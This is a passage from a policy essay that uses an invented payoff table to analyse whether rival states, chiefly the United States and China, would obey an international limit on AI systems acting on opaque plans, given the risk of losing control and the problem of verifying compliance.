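The best reply is that a victory is worth less if the winner may lose control of its own system. Suppose two equally capable states each value sharing the benefits of AI at 50, winning outright at 100, losing at 0, and a disaster that strikes both at −100. A state that breaks the limit alone wins, and if both break it each has an even chance. Breaking the limit also carries a risk of disaster, which for simplicity is the same whether one state breaks it or both do, and is zero if both obey. These are one state's expected payoffs:

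| Risk of disaster | This state's choice | Rival obeys | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Obey | 50 | −10 |
| 10% | Break the limit | 80 | 35 |
| 30% | Obey | 50 | −30 |
| 30% | Break the limit | 40 | 5 |

At a risk of 10%, each state does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does. A penalty would have to be worth more than 45, nearly as much as the shared benefits, to make obeying the better choice in both cases. Above a risk of 25%, a state that expects its rival to obey does better by obeying too, even without a penalty. Shared danger can therefore give rivals a reason to obey, as the threat to close the New York and London markets did in 1987.

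But it does so only if each state trusts the other. With a risk of 30%, a state that expects its rival to break the limit still does better by breaking it too. It does better by obeying only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will obey. If it thinks losing would be as bad as the disaster, it must be about 88% sure. The numbers are invented, but under any similar assumptions, a state that fears losing more must be more confident that its rival will obey.

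Both states also have to believe in the danger. A state that puts the risk at 10% will break the limit even if its rival puts the risk at 30% and complies. Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* take the risk of losing control seriously, and Xi has said that AI must stay under human control. Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that he either thinks the risk is small or cares more about keeping the American lead. A worse incident than the one at Hugging Face could change these views quickly, as the debt crisis changed Congress's view of bank capital.

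The objection may overstate how permanent a lead would be. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, which suggests that it does not consider its lead safe from theft. If a rival can copy a winning system within months, a state gains less by breaking the limit on opaque plans. It gains less still if most of the lead comes from plans that people can understand, because the limit would allow those. Nobody yet knows how much of the advantage would depend on opaque plans.

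The objection and the reply both matter less among American developers. They too may fear that a competitor will gain a permanent lead, but Congress can bind them all with one law and give inspectors the right to enter their facilities. The United States and China would each have to verify for itself that the other was complying. Neither could learn from the incident channel or the exchange of testing practices whether the other's officials were acting on plans they could not understand.
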